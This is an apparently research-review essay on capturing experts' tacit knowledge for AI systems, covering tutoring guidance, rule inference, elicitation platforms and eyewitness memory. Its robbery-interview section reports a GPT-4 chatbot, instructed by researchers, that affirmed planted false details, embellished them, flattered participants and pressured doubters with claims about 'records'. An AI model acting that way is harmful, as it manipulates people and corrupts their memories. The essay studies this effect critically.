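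The trial shows that an assistant built from interviews with teachers can help real pupils, at least in the short term, but end-of-year maths scores did not improve significantly. The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the teachers' decision model, because the other tutors had no AI assistant. Cho and colleagues did not test their guidance with pupils, so it is not known whether kinder replies from novices would improve learning.

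### Why a high score does not show fidelity

Cho and colleagues interpret their results as confirming Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell. On their account, the teachers' replies contained knowledge the teachers could not express in interviews, and GPT-4o put it into words. Three features of the results make this interpretation hard to accept.

Even when GPT-4o had seen no expert replies, its guidance did as well as the interview-based guidance, with no statistically significant difference in either study. Whatever made this guidance useful came from GPT-4o's training, not from these teachers. A good score therefore cannot show that the knowledge in the guidance came from the experts it is supposed to describe.

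The guidance written from the conversations scored higher than the guidance written without them, so the conversations helped. But besides the experts' replies, they showed GPT-4o what the lessons covered, how young the pupils were, how short the messages were and how novices replied. Any of this could have made its advice more practical. The study did not test guidance written from the same conversations with only the experts' replies removed, so it doesn't show how much the experts contributed.

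The second difficulty is that GPT-4o's replies scored higher than the teachers', by 0.68 points when it used the guidance from the conversations. If the guidance had only captured how the teachers reply, following it should have produced replies about as good as theirs. The higher scores mean that GPT-4o's replies differed from the teachers' in some way that the judge preferred. That is good if the aim is to help pupils, but it is slight evidence that the guidance doesn't accurately describe how the teachers reply.

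The earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues also shows that a model can be useful without being faithful to experts' decisions. GPT-4 chose from a narrower range of strategies and intentions than the teachers did, yet its replies scored just as well with its own choices as with theirs. *T-FIX* (2025) makes the related point that a language model's explanation can seem reasonable to an ordinary reader without addressing the features that experts in the field think critical.

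Researchers could test the guidance's fidelity by checking whether it helps people predict the teachers' choices in held-out cases. The data already exist, because the teachers recorded the error, strategy and intention they had in mind for each mistake. Researchers could also ask the teachers to check the guidance. Cho and colleagues report neither test.

The third problem is the standard of comparison. Cho and colleagues call the interview-based guidance the "human best effort", but the teachers were helping to design a scheme for labelling decisions, not trying to write the best possible instructions for a novice. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the scheme general so that people who knew little maths could use it, and they wrote explanations and examples of the options. The version in Cho and colleagues' study has only the labels, such as "right-idea" and "imprecise". A novice would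 have to work out what these mean and then choose among eleven strategies, whereas GPT-4o's guidance consisted of instructions in full sentences.

The interview-based guidance was a weak baseline. In one of Cho and colleagues' checks, which adjusted for differences between participants, novices given this guidance did not do significantly better than novices given none. The teachers may well have known things they could not put into words, as the surgeons seem to have, but the same result could have arisen if they could have explained everything and nobody had asked them for instructions. A fairer comparison would use a page of advice written by the teachers for new tutors, perhaps with an interviewer's help.

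### Generic advice and more examples

Cho and colleagues ran several checks to support their claim that GPT-4o had learned from the experts. In one, they replaced its guidance with tips from university websites. Two sets of tips covered correcting students in any subject, and two others covered tutoring writing, particularly for students working in a second language. The researchers also made versions of the writing tips that replaced words such as "writing" with mathematical ones.

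The guidance from the conversations beat both sets of writing tips, by 0.59 and 0.26 points, and still beat them after the researchers swapped the words, which shows that the content of the advice matters. However, it did not score significantly higher overall than either set of general tips. It scored higher on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, but both sets of general tips scored higher on caring, one of them significantly. When the researchers let GPT-4o search all 420 training conversations instead of reading 320, its guidance also beat the general tips overall.

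The advantage in usefulness is the best evidence that GPT-4o learned something about teaching maths from the conversations, but it does not show whether GPT-4o learned this from the experts' replies or from the rest of the conversations.

The check also shows how little the overall score depends on expertise in maths. The better set of writing tips, which were about helping people write in a second language, scored 0.26 points below the guidance from the conversations. The interview-based guidance, a decision model that maths teachers had spent months developing, scored 0.25 points below it. After the words had been swapped, the writing tips scored only 0.21 points below. These small differences mean little individually, but the score barely separates the two kinds of advice, so it is a poor way to find out whose knowledge a text contains.

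Another check varied the number of example conversations used to write the guidance. With one to three, scores were unstable and close to or below the experts'. With more, they rose above the experts' and then levelled off. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o was learning patterns in the teachers' decisions and not just copying their style, but a model that was picking up style would also do better with more examples. Guidance written with no examples also scored about 0.4 points above the experts, though the difference was not significant, so the first few examples may have made GPT-4o's advice worse, perhaps because it overgeneralised from them.

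### Other models and human raters

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is old by the standards of late 2026, so newer models might give different results. Cho and colleagues repeated the whole first study with two models Anthropic released in autumn 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With both models, the guidance from the conversations again beat the interview-based guidance, and replies written with the models' guidance scored higher than the experts' own replies.

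But with these models, the three kinds of model-written guidance did not differ significantly. Guidance written without any examples did about as well as guidance written from hundreds of them. This casts doubt on the claim that the models were extracting the teachers' knowledge, because the expert replies made no measurable difference. The result would be expected if newer models can already write good teaching advice without examples. If so, as models improve, the usefulness of their guidance will become a worse measure of how faithfully it reports what experts know.

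A weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, gave the opposite result. Its guidance did not improve its replies, and the experts' own replies scored higher. Cho and colleagues conclude that the method needs a sufficiently capable model. That seems right, but Claude 3 Haiku learned from the examples, followed the guidance and judged the replies, so the result does not show which of these it did poorly.

GPT-4o had also judged its own replies in the main study, so it may have favoured them. To test this, the researchers had xAI's Grok 4 Fast score the same replies, and the main findings held. They also recruited eight people with experience of tutoring maths to rate 40 replies. Agreement between GPT-4o and the tutors was 0.71 overall, where 1 means the same ranking. It was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, the rating that matters most for learning.

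This makes GPT-4o a reasonable judge of which replies are better. It does not confirm that human raters would prefer replies written with one set of guidance over those written with another. The 40 replies came from seven sources, including the novices and the experts, so there were too few from each to detect a difference of a quarter of a point.

People might judge the experts more favourably than GPT-4o did. The teachers recruited by Wang and colleagues rated the experts' replies well above those of every model they tested, whereas GPT-4o gave the experts' replies almost the same scores as its own unguided ones. Part of the change may be because GPT-4o is a better model than GPT-4, but the definition of a useful reply had also changed. Cho and colleagues added a requirement that it lead pupils to correct themselves instead of giving them the answer. This is sensible, but the experts had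 written their replies without knowing about it. One of them helped a pupil subtract 6 from 15 by counting down from 14 to 9, which gives the answer away.

The experts may also have lost points because they were planning further ahead. Teachers had found one message too short to carry out their strategy, so Wang and colleagues let them write an imagined response from the pupil and then continue. A judge scoring a single reply can find a good opening question less helpful than a complete explanation.

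### Rules inferred from auditors' decisions

Inferred rules did much less well in a study from a different industry, which compared them with the experts' decisions. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded two expert auditors at a Chinese delivery company as they handled disputes over who was liable for damaged parcels. A language model turned the records into 62 rules for approving or rejecting each claim. The researchers then gave the rules to five language models and checked how often the models' decisions matched the correct outcomes.

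On an initial set of 111 cases, the rules made almost no difference. The models were right 69.2% of the time with the rules and 70.3% without them. On another 139 cases, the rules made strong models worse. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 82.7% to 74.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 84.2% to 77.0%. Zha and colleagues suggest that the models followed the written rules even when their own reasoning was better. A weaker model, Kimi, improved by almost 23 percentage points, so the rules could appear helpful or harmful depending on the model tested.

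The researchers then spent eight rounds studying the errors and correcting the rules, which revealed some habits that the first version had missed. For example, when a reviewer began a comment with "C:", they were reassigning liability, which amounted to approving the claim. No document explained this. The auditors seem to have learned it through practice, and one of them could presumably have explained it if anyone had known to ask.

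The corrected rules raised average accuracy to 78.9% on the 111 cases, but the researchers had used those cases to make the corrections. On the 139 new cases, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 77.2% with the corrected rules, still below its score with no rules. The rules did improve its accuracy in identifying the category of the decision, from 36.7% to 48.0%. The auditors' records evidently contained some knowledge that the model lacked, but only the comparison with real decisions showed which parts of the rules had captured it.

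## KUPAS MASTER and the BC Protocol: collecting expertise for AI systems

Two projects from 2026 collect what experts know so that AI systems can use it. KUPAS MASTER is a commercial platform that turns people's work files and interviews into thousands of short entries, which an AI agent looks up to answer questions. The BC Protocol has an expert talk through decisions with a skilled questioner and turns the recordings into text for training language models. Both projects measured the quality of the resulting text, but neither tested whether it matches what the experts said, believe or do.

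### The practitioners and their files

Shanghai Kupas Technology and Tongji University describe the platform in a technical report, *KUPAS MASTER* (2026). The report covers 20 people picked at random from users who had given permission. They work in accounting, firefighting, healthcare, rail transport and other fields, and one mediates disputes over workplace injuries. The report's title uses the term "master practitioners" for them, but the team counts anyone with practical knowledge of a specific task as experienced and gives no measure of how skilled the 20 were.

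The practitioners supplied 1,576 files, between 2 and 378 each, including case files, official standards, training materials and interviews. The team cites the critical decision method and wants records of particular cases, but much of the material is general. The practitioner who deals with high blood pressure supplied two national guidelines and a list of the data fields used in follow-up visits. Any doctor could obtain the guidelines, so this material gave the platform little personal experience to capture. The injury mediator, by contrast, supplied only two interview files.

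The platform writes up each case under six headings: context, cues, judgement, action, boundaries and outcome. In the mediator's work, the context might be an injured construction worker who wants compensation, and the cues would include medical records and insurance documents. One boundary is that a mediator cannot replace a court. The software then looks for nine kinds of knowledge, such as what the person noticed first, what they expected to happen and what they would never do.

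The results go into six libraries: rules, constraints, best practices, past mistakes, unusual cases and "skills", which are step-by-step procedures the agent can carry out. The 20 practitioners' material produced 23,024 entries, which the platform merged into 13,113. Software, including language models, writes the entries, but the team does not say who conducted or transcribed the interviews.

### Keeping a rule's conditions

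The team has considered how a paraphrase can change what someone said. If a practitioner says a machine felt "slightly hot", the software should turn this into a temperature range only when measurements or an agreed definition support it. Each entry should also show whether a statement came from direct observation, the practitioner's account or a model's suggestion.

*KUPAS MASTER* exactly defines one kind of error, in which the software's version of a rule applies to different situations than the practitioner's rule does. A rule *r* has prerequisites *P* and exclusions *E*, and it applies to the set of situations *D*(*r*) in which *P* is true and *E* is false. If the practitioner's rule is *s* and the software's version is *e*, the software has added the situations in *D*(*e*) but not in *D*(*s*) and lost those in *D*(*s*) but not in *D*(*e*), and both sets should be empty.

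For example, a practitioner might ask for verification before assigning a cause during initial intake, except when an emergency procedure applies. A version of this rule without the exception would also cover emergencies, which the practitioner had excluded.

This is a clear test of fidelity to an expert's words, but it works only if the expert has stated the conditions. A pear grower who says "Firmness, mostly" has not said when firmness stops mattering, and someone has to work that out before there is a rule to compare. The team does not report how many of the 13,113 entries pass the test.

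The platform handles disagreement sensibly because it avoids averaging incompatible rules. If two practitioners recommend different actions because they work under different conditions, it keeps both recommendations and records the conditions. If they contradict each other under the same conditions, neither version should become an active rule until a reviewer has looked at both.

However, people had checked very few entries. The records include automated reviews of 818 candidate entries from eight practitioners, and the software passed 486 of them. Human reviewers had finished checking nine, and another 331 were waiting for human review. The reviewer may also be a different practitioner from the one who supplied the material. That reviewer can judge whether an entry is good advice but can't confirm that it is what the original expert meant.

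### What the KUPAS evaluation measured

The team compared three versions of an agent on 177 professional questions. The first had only a language model, the second could also search the practitioners' original files, and the third used the libraries and skills. An LLM judge scored each answer out of 100 on seven qualities, including correctness, use of evidence and depth of professional judgement. The versions averaged 70.6, 79.8 and 89.6 respectively, and the third beat the second on 176 of the 177 questions.

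One question was whether a traffic accident on a detour to collect a child after work could count as a workplace injury. The first version gave a general checklist, and the second cited the relevant regulations. The third also made clear that a mediator does not decide whether an injury officially counts as work-related.

The second and third versions drew on the same files, which suggests that the extra ten points came from how the platform had processed the material or from the additional steps the agent took. The third version took an average of 57 seconds per answer, compared with 34 for the second.

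The number of entries barely correlated with the gain over searching the files (0.07), and a community Party secretary with 36 entries had the second-highest score. The team concludes that small, focused collections work well. But the result could also arise if the judge preferred answers with procedures, checks and stated limits, regardless of whose knowledge they contained.

*KUPAS MASTER* does not test fidelity to the practitioners. No person scored the answers, and the team does not report comparing the entries with the interviews. They mention that a model built from past cases could be tested on held-out ones, but report no such test. As with the guidance for maths tutors, useful content could have come from the language model's training rather than the interviews. The mediator's two interviews produced 167 entries, and the scores cannot show how many the mediator would recognise. The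 simplest check would be to ask the mediator to review them.

### A dialogue between two people

The BC Protocol uses far less material and keeps the expert talking. In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) name the method after themselves. B is Bo Zou, who asks the questions, and C is Chao Xu, an expert in fiction, particularly detective stories and Japanese youth mysteries. Each conversation concerns one of Xu's judgements about a story, such as why a plot turn works. The method therefore draws more on specific decisions than on general statements, although these decisions are judgements about fiction, not incidents with a known outcome.

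B's main task is to notice when C has skipped a step. Zou and Xu argue that B should know enough to follow the conversation but not enough to share all of C's assumptions, which they call "calibrated ignorance". A complete outsider would prompt C to give a beginner's lecture, while a fellow expert would leave too much unquestioned. The two talk as equals because an expert treated as an authority may start to perform.

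B has no script, because Zou and Xu consider good questioning a tacit skill too and would rather select the questioner carefully than write detailed instructions. B also decides when to stop, since C would tend to stop as soon as a point seemed obvious, which is where an expert is likely to leave something out. But Zou and Xu acknowledge that if B presses for too long, C will begin to invent justifications. This happened to the boy at the wheel of fortune, and the protocol has no independent way to detect when it has started.

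The strongest questions change one of C's unstated assumptions. B might ask, "Suppose the reader already knew that the brother was lying. Would you still keep this scene?" As with the "what if" questions in the critical decision method, C has to predict rather than remember. B can also offer a deliberately wrong conclusion for C to correct. That may work with a confident expert, but a tired or polite one might accept the conclusion, and the recording would then contain B's mistake as C's opinion.

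### Why they prefer natural reasoning to rules

Zou and Xu argue that expert systems lost much of experts' judgement by making them express it as if-then rules, and that these systems coped badly with unexpected situations. Language models can learn from ordinary prose, so experts' reasoning can stay in the form in which they spoke it. Zou and Xu want the text to be a "chain of thought", meaning written reasoning that leads to a conclusion.

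They particularly value the hesitations and changes of mind that an expert would delete from a written explanation, so they insist on speech and ask for self-corrections to be preserved in editing. This should help with some of the problems of paraphrase, since a reader learns more from "Firmness, mostly, though not if it's been hot" than from a tidy threshold.

Rules are easier to test than natural speech, an advantage that Zou and Xu don't mention. Anyone can apply a rule to a new case and check whether it gives the expert's answer, whereas two readers may draw different predictions from the same page of hesitant reasoning. Natural speech may also be an inaccurate account of a decision. When C corrects himself in response to B, he may be reasoning afresh about a judgement he originally made in another way.

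The editing can change the account too. After transcription, someone divides the conversation into separate judgements, removes small talk and minor follow-up questions, and turns the rest into coherent paragraphs. Zou and Xu do not specify who does this. Without those questions, a reader may not be able to tell whether C volunteered an idea or took it from B.

The editor also discards passages with incomplete reasoning or logical gaps. Some of those gaps may occur where C relied on knowledge he could not put into words, so the finished collection could make his judgement look more explicit than it is. The protocol has no step where C checks the edited text. Xu is an author of the paper and could presumably have objected to any errors, but an expert hired by a company might never see the edited text.

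### Natural, but no more explicit

To test the method, Zou and Xu took 20 pieces of reasoning from their conversations and compared them with 20 that Xu wrote alone on the same topics. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored every piece from 1 to 5 on five qualities, without being told how it had been produced.

| Quality | Dialogue | Written alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 |
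| Amount of information for its length | 3.02 | 4.07 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Unspoken premises put into words | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Key claims tested by changing a premise | 1.50 | 1.20 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Every dialogue scored higher than every written piece on naturalness, which Zou and Xu call an overwhelming advantage. But this result was almost guaranteed, because the judges' instructions defined naturalness as preserving hesitation, trial and error, and self-correction. These are common in speech, and the editors had deliberately kept them in the dialogues, whereas people remove them when they write.

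The experiment also doesn't show that B was needed. Zou and Xu expect someone talking alone into a recorder to leave more traces of trial and error than someone writing. A recording of Xu talking alone would have separated the effect of speaking from the effect of being questioned.

The score for unspoken premises is the most relevant to tacit knowledge, and the dialogue made no difference to it. Zou and Xu suggest three plausible reasons: the judges may have given Xu credit for technical terms that only pointed to a hidden premise, Xu may be unusually explicit when he writes, and Zou had no special training in this kind of questioning. The judges agreed with one another more on this measure than on the other four, though still not closely. On the current evidence, questioning made Xu's reasoning sound more spontaneous but did not bring out more of what he had left unsaid.

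Collecting the 20 pieces took only about three hours of conversation. But the study involved one pair of people, who had invented the method, and one subject, which has no correct answers. Nobody in the study trained a model on the text. Nor did anyone test its fidelity by comparing the edited text with Xu's beliefs or using it to predict his judgements of other stories.

### An agent that questions simulated employees

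In many organisations, the knowledge someone needs is spread among several people, and nobody knows who has it. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, designed an agent to find it. The agent must describe a company database table, including what each column means. It starts with an employee near the bottom of the hierarchy, asks a question and updates its description. It scores the description, looks for gaps, and decides whether to continue or move on. If an employee recommends a colleague, the agent questions that person next.

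The researchers tested the agent in 864 simulated runs, set in invented companies of 20, 75 or 200 employees. One employee, "patient zero", knew everything about the table, and the facts spread from there through the company like an infection. The rate at which employees passed on a fact fell over time according to *β*(*t*) = *β*₀*e*^(−*γt*), where *β*₀ is the starting rate and *γ* sets how fast it falls, so most employees learned only some of the facts or none. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played both the agent and the employees.

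Zuin and colleagues report "full-knowledge recall" of 94.9%, but this means only that in 820 of the 864 runs, the final description mentioned every column. The agent had the table's name and columns before it spoke to anyone, so it could have met this standard by copying them.

The other scores are more informative than the 94.9% figure, which overstates how much the agent recovered. An LLM judge gave the column descriptions 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness to the originals but only 2.65 for coherence. A measure of how closely the wording matched averaged 0.17 out of 1, though a low score is not surprising when a description uses different words.

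The simulation was better suited to testing the agent's search. In most runs the agent never spoke to patient zero, and doing so had almost no relation to how faithful its descriptions were. This suggests that an agent can piece together facts from several people without finding the one person who knows them all. The researchers were starting to use the agent with real employees at Kunumi, where they work. They mention better documentation there but give no figures.

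### Why simulated experts cannot have tacit knowledge to recover

Simulated employees cannot test whether an interviewer recovers tacit knowledge, because their knowledge is already in words. The researchers gave each employee a written description of what that person knew about the table, so even the most skilful questioning could only get them to repeat or rephrase it. A neonatal nurse who thinks that a baby "just looked funny" has no such description and has to work out, perhaps for the first time, what she saw.

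A researcher could tell a simulated expert to be forgetful or to answer vaguely. This would make the interview harder, but the knowledge it left out would still be written in its instructions, so in Collins's terms it would imitate only relational knowledge. A simulated expert also lacks years of real decisions that might contradict its explanation. And if the interviewer and the expert are the same model, the interviewer may guess correctly from their shared training, and the guess will look like something it learned from the interview.

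The advantage of simulation is that researchers know exactly what the "expert" knows, so they can see which facts a report leaves out and which it adds. They can never do this completely with a person. Simulation is therefore a reasonable way to test the paraphrase and the combination of several accounts. Simulated interviewees can also expose an interviewer's poor conduct, such as the repetitive questioning that *InterviewPlayground* (2026) found in both simulated and human interviews.

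Simulated people are too easy to interview, even on ordinary questions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same parts. The models were too cooperative and tended to give all their information at the start. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human behaviour, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. Playing a customer is very different from explaining expert judgement, but a simulated expert who volunteered everything would be just as misleading a test of an AI interviewer.

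In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 21 researchers practised interviews on simulated participants and met a similar problem. They found the practice useful for revising their questions, but warned that cooperative answers could hide weak questions. They also had trouble telling an unfamiliar insight from a model's error, which could discourage them from following up a surprising detail. In a real interview, that detail might be the most valuable thing the expert mentions, as the nurses' 25 unpublished cues were.

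Some researchers have gone further and let a model replace the expert. In *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach (2025) interviewed ChatGPT alongside human experts and found it faster and more structured. The journal rejected the paper. One reviewer asked whether anyone had checked that ChatGPT's answers were correct, and another objected that there were only two human experts.

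### Questioning an expert about an existing document

In *Interrogatory LLM* (2026), the software developer Martin Fowler describes a simpler use of an AI interviewer. A person asks a language model to question them until it has enough information to write a document, such as a software specification. Fowler got the idea from the programmer Harper Reed. Reed's prompt, which Willison quotes in *My LLM codegen workflow atm*, tells the model to "Ask me one question at a time". This lets each question build on the last answer. Fowler found that he often had to remind the model to follow this instruction.

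Fowler also suggests giving the model a finished document and having it interview an expert to check the document's accuracy. He observes that people often find reviewing hard, especially when a document is badly written, and thinks a conversation might get more out of them. In software engineering, *Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) similarly proposed giving reviewers questions that they could answer only by working with the design.

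This should help because an expert reading a draft can approve a sentence that sounds familiar, and may not notice what is missing. Answering a question makes them produce their own account, which the model can then compare with the document. If they answer before seeing the draft, its wording is also less likely to change what they remember thinking.

Suppose a harvesting guide says that a pear grower starts picking when the fruit reaches a certain firmness. She might approve this because it matches what she says she does. A model could instead ask, "What made you start when you did last year?" If she mentions the weather forecast, the guide has left something out. She may still be mistaken about her reason, so it would help to compare her answer with her records for other seasons.

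Fowler suggests this technique but reports no test of it. Its success would depend largely on how the model used the document. If the model asked, "You start picking when the fruit reaches the right firmness, don't you?", the grower would still be reviewing the draft, one sentence at a time, and with more pressure to agree. A model that asked only about the document's contents would also miss anything its writer hadn't thought to include.

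## A witness experiment: leading questions from a chatbot that agrees

A pear grower who hears "You start picking when the fruit reaches the right firmness, don't you?" may say yes to be polite. Her answer would be wrong, but her memory would be intact, and a better question could still get the truth later. It would be worse if the question changed what she remembered. Psychologists who study eyewitnesses have spent fifty years trying to separate these two effects, and some have recently used a language model as the interviewer.

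### How one verb changed people's answers

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. Only the verb in the question varied. The students' average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour when the question said the cars "smashed" into each other, 39.3 when it said "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

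The real speed made less difference than the verb. Students estimated 37.7 miles per hour for a staged crash at 20, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two crashes at 40. They evidently had little idea of the speed, so a hint as slight as a verb could change their estimates.

A student unsure whether to say 30 or 40 might have chosen based on the verb without remembering the crash any differently. To test this, Loftus and Palmer showed another 150 students a film of a four-second accident. They asked 50 about the speed using "smashed", asked 50 using "hit", and did not ask the other 50 about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the others. Loftus and Palmer proposed that people merge what they saw with what they learn afterwards, and then cannot tell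 which source a detail came from.

However, a student who remembered only that the cars had "smashed" might have inferred that there was probably glass. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people also repeat false details because they think the researchers expect it. Participants watched a car accident made in a video game and later read other witnesses' statements, some of which named the wrong traffic sign. Misled participants chose the right sign less often. The effect shrank but did not disappear when participants had four options and bet points on their answers, so expectation seems to explain only part of it. The results were more consistent with false information blocking or overwriting the memory than with false information just coming to mind more easily, though the researchers are cautious about this. If the memory is overwritten,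 asking a better question later will not recover the original.

### The robbery interview

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, used the same idea to test a chatbot. They recruited 200 people online and showed them a silent security-camera film, two and a half minutes long, of an armed robbery in a shop. After a short game of Pac-Man, the participants went into one of four groups of 50:

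- The control group answered no questions at this stage.
- The survey group filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading.
- The scripted chatbot group answered the same questions one at a time. The researchers told them that they were talking to an AI police chatbot, which went on to the next question without commenting on their answers.
- The generative chatbot group also answered these questions for an "AI police chatbot", but OpenAI's GPT-4 commented on their answers.

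Each misleading question included a false detail but was about something else. One was whether there was a security camera where the robbers dropped off their car, although they had come on foot. Another was whether a customer got down on the ground when the robber with the tattoo threatened him, although no robber had a tattoo. The false details in the other three were a knife, a backpack and a brown hoodie.

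Chan and colleagues write that the generative chatbot was instructed to agree with people and reinforce their answers. It was told to call an answer "in line with the evidence", or something similar, if the answer matched either the truth or the planted detail. It usually added details of its own too. When one participant said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot said this was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

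But the chatbot also contradicted people who resisted. When one participant was not sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match the records and that a tattoo might have been easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen one. Such a reply is closer to pressure from an authority than to flattery, so the experiment tested more than the effect of a chatbot agreeing with people.

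After another break, everyone answered follow-up questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). The researchers counted any answer above 4 about one of the five planted details as a false memory. They scored confidence from 0 to 3, according to how far above 4 the answer was. A week later, 194 of the participants answered the same questions again.

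| Group | False memories out of five, same day | One week later | Confidence in them, same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 1.02 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Survey | 1.08 | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

On the day, people who talked to the generative chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as the control group, and significantly more than either of the other groups. They got an average of 1.82 of the five answers wrong, which the paper reports as 36.4%. In places, the paper mistakenly describes this figure as the share of people misled.

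A week later, the control group was the only one with significantly fewer false memories than the generative chatbot group. The generative chatbot group's count had barely changed, but the control and survey groups' counts had risen closer to it. Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from a chatbot are more stable. Another possible explanation is that the first follow-up questionnaire had mentioned the car, the tattoo and the other details to everyone, including people who had never encountered them before.

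The confidence scores for false memories partly reflect how many false memories each group had. A counted false memory scores at least 1, so a group can average less than 1 only if people with no false memories count as zero. Confidence in true memories was about the same in all four groups.

Participants who were more interested in crime investigations formed more false memories, as did those who knew more about AI but had used chatbots less. The first finding is a small reason not to assume that people who care about a topic are harder to mislead, though interest in a subject is not the same as expertise.

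### Separating the question from the reply

The survey group had 0.54 more false memories than the control group, mainly, it seems, because the questions contained false premises. Asking the same questions through a scripted chatbot made no significant difference, so the chat format and the police label probably mattered little on their own. GPT-4's replies added another 0.48, so they seem to have done about as much harm as the false premises.

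It is harder to say which part of the replies did the harm. The chatbot agreed with people, repeated the false detail, embellished it, gave praise and appealed to records or other witnesses. Repetition alone might have been enough. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people accepted false information more often after three exposures than after one. To isolate the effect of agreement, the researchers would have needed a chatbot that said only "That's right."

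The experiment would also have needed a group that received agreeing replies to neutral questions, because everyone who received GPT-4's replies had answered misleading questions. A chatbot that asks neutral questions plants no details, but its agreement might still make a person more confident in an honest mistake. The experiment does not show how often that happens.

The experiment also does not show how an ordinary AI interviewer behaves. GPT-4 misled people because the researchers wrote misleading questions and told it to ask them. Other researchers have directly tested whether newer models ask leading questions without such instructions.

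Some of the same researchers later compared a chatbot with written text. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary, some discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot, and some did neither. The misleading summary produced false memories, but the misleading chatbot produced significantly more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes that the study tested memory immediately and that the article had no personal importance to the participants. Still, the study suggests that a false claim can be more persuasive in conversation than in writing, which is a concern if an AI interviewer introduces its own ideas.

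Chatbots can also help people remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), 90 people watched a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, 30 of them answered questions from a chatbot that followed British police guidance, and 30 answered similar questions from a person. The other 30 answered no questions. A week later, an interviewer questioned everyone face to face. People who had used the chatbot recalled 56.7 correct details on average, compared with 52.5 for those who had spoken to a person and 38.2 for those who had answered no questions. Their accuracy was 89%, 90% and 85% respectively. Recalling an event soon afterwards seems to strengthen the memory, and a chatbot can prompt this as well as a person can if it asks suitable questions.

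### Whether experts are harder to mislead

Experts have some advantages over these witnesses. They are recalling their own work, which they may have done for decades, and a false statement about their field should strike them as odd.

In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested this with graduate students in biology and history. The illusion is named after a question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, which people often answer even though they know it was Noah. The students looked for errors while answering similar questions, such as one about the US state where the forty-niners searched for oil (they were after gold). They caught more errors in their own field than outside it, and were less likely to repeat them later. But they still missed some, even when the errors were in bold and underlined. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found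 in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that missing an error can harm memory afterwards.

This is a reason to be cautious about the BC Protocol's tactic of giving an expert a deliberately wrong conclusion to correct. An expert would probably notice many such errors, but not all.

People can also accept false details about an intense personal experience. *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events* (Morgan, Southwick and colleagues, 2013) studied 861 US military personnel in survival training, which included captivity in a mock prison camp. An instructor interrogated each of them alone for about 30 minutes, and could slap or punch those who did not cooperate. After their release, 158 of them answered neutral questions, such as whether there was a telephone in the room. Another 372 answered leading questions, such as a request to describe the telephone.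 In the neutral group, 10% reported a telephone, compared with 98% in the leading group. The figures were 3% and 27% for a weapon, and 2.5% and 20% for glasses on the interrogator.

These figures show how much a question can change an answer, but not whether it changed anyone's memory, because the leading questions were also the memory test. Someone told to describe a telephone may do so just to comply, like the boy who was pressed to explain the wheel of fortune.

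Another part of the study gives better evidence of a lasting effect. About an hour after the interrogation, a researcher showed 85 other trainees a photograph of a man who had not interrogated them and asked, as they looked at it, whether "your interrogator" had given them food or a blanket. Later, 65 of the 85 picked this man out of nine photographs as their interrogator, compared with 13 of the 158 in the neutral group. Morgan and colleagues note that the trainees had learned to resist propaganda. They were also short of food and sleep, so a rested professional might do better.

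Experts can mistake familiarity with something for a memory of seeing it on a particular occasion. In *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, experts tried to remember which logos they had seen earlier in the experiment. They were more likely to say they had seen logos from their own field, whether or not they had, because they already knew those logos and could not tell where the familiarity came from. When the researchers used new photographs instead, the experts remembered those from their own field better than others. Familiarity might also make it easy for a nurse who has seen mottled skin on dozens of babies to believe that one particular baby had it.

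Loftus and colleagues report that people accept false information more readily as the original memory fades. An expert describing an unusual case may be recalling it from several years ago. Loftus and colleagues also report that even people with exceptional memories for their own lives are no less susceptible than others.

Experts are probably easiest to mislead about their tacit knowledge. If an interviewer wrongly assumes that the baby Darlene noticed had a fever, Darlene can object, because she remembers from the chart that the temperature was falling. But if the interviewer asks whether the mottled skin made her stop, she has little to check the suggestion against. The skin was mottled, the explanation makes medical sense, and she may never have known what first caught her eye. Loftus and Palmer's students were in a similar position when they had to estimate a speed.

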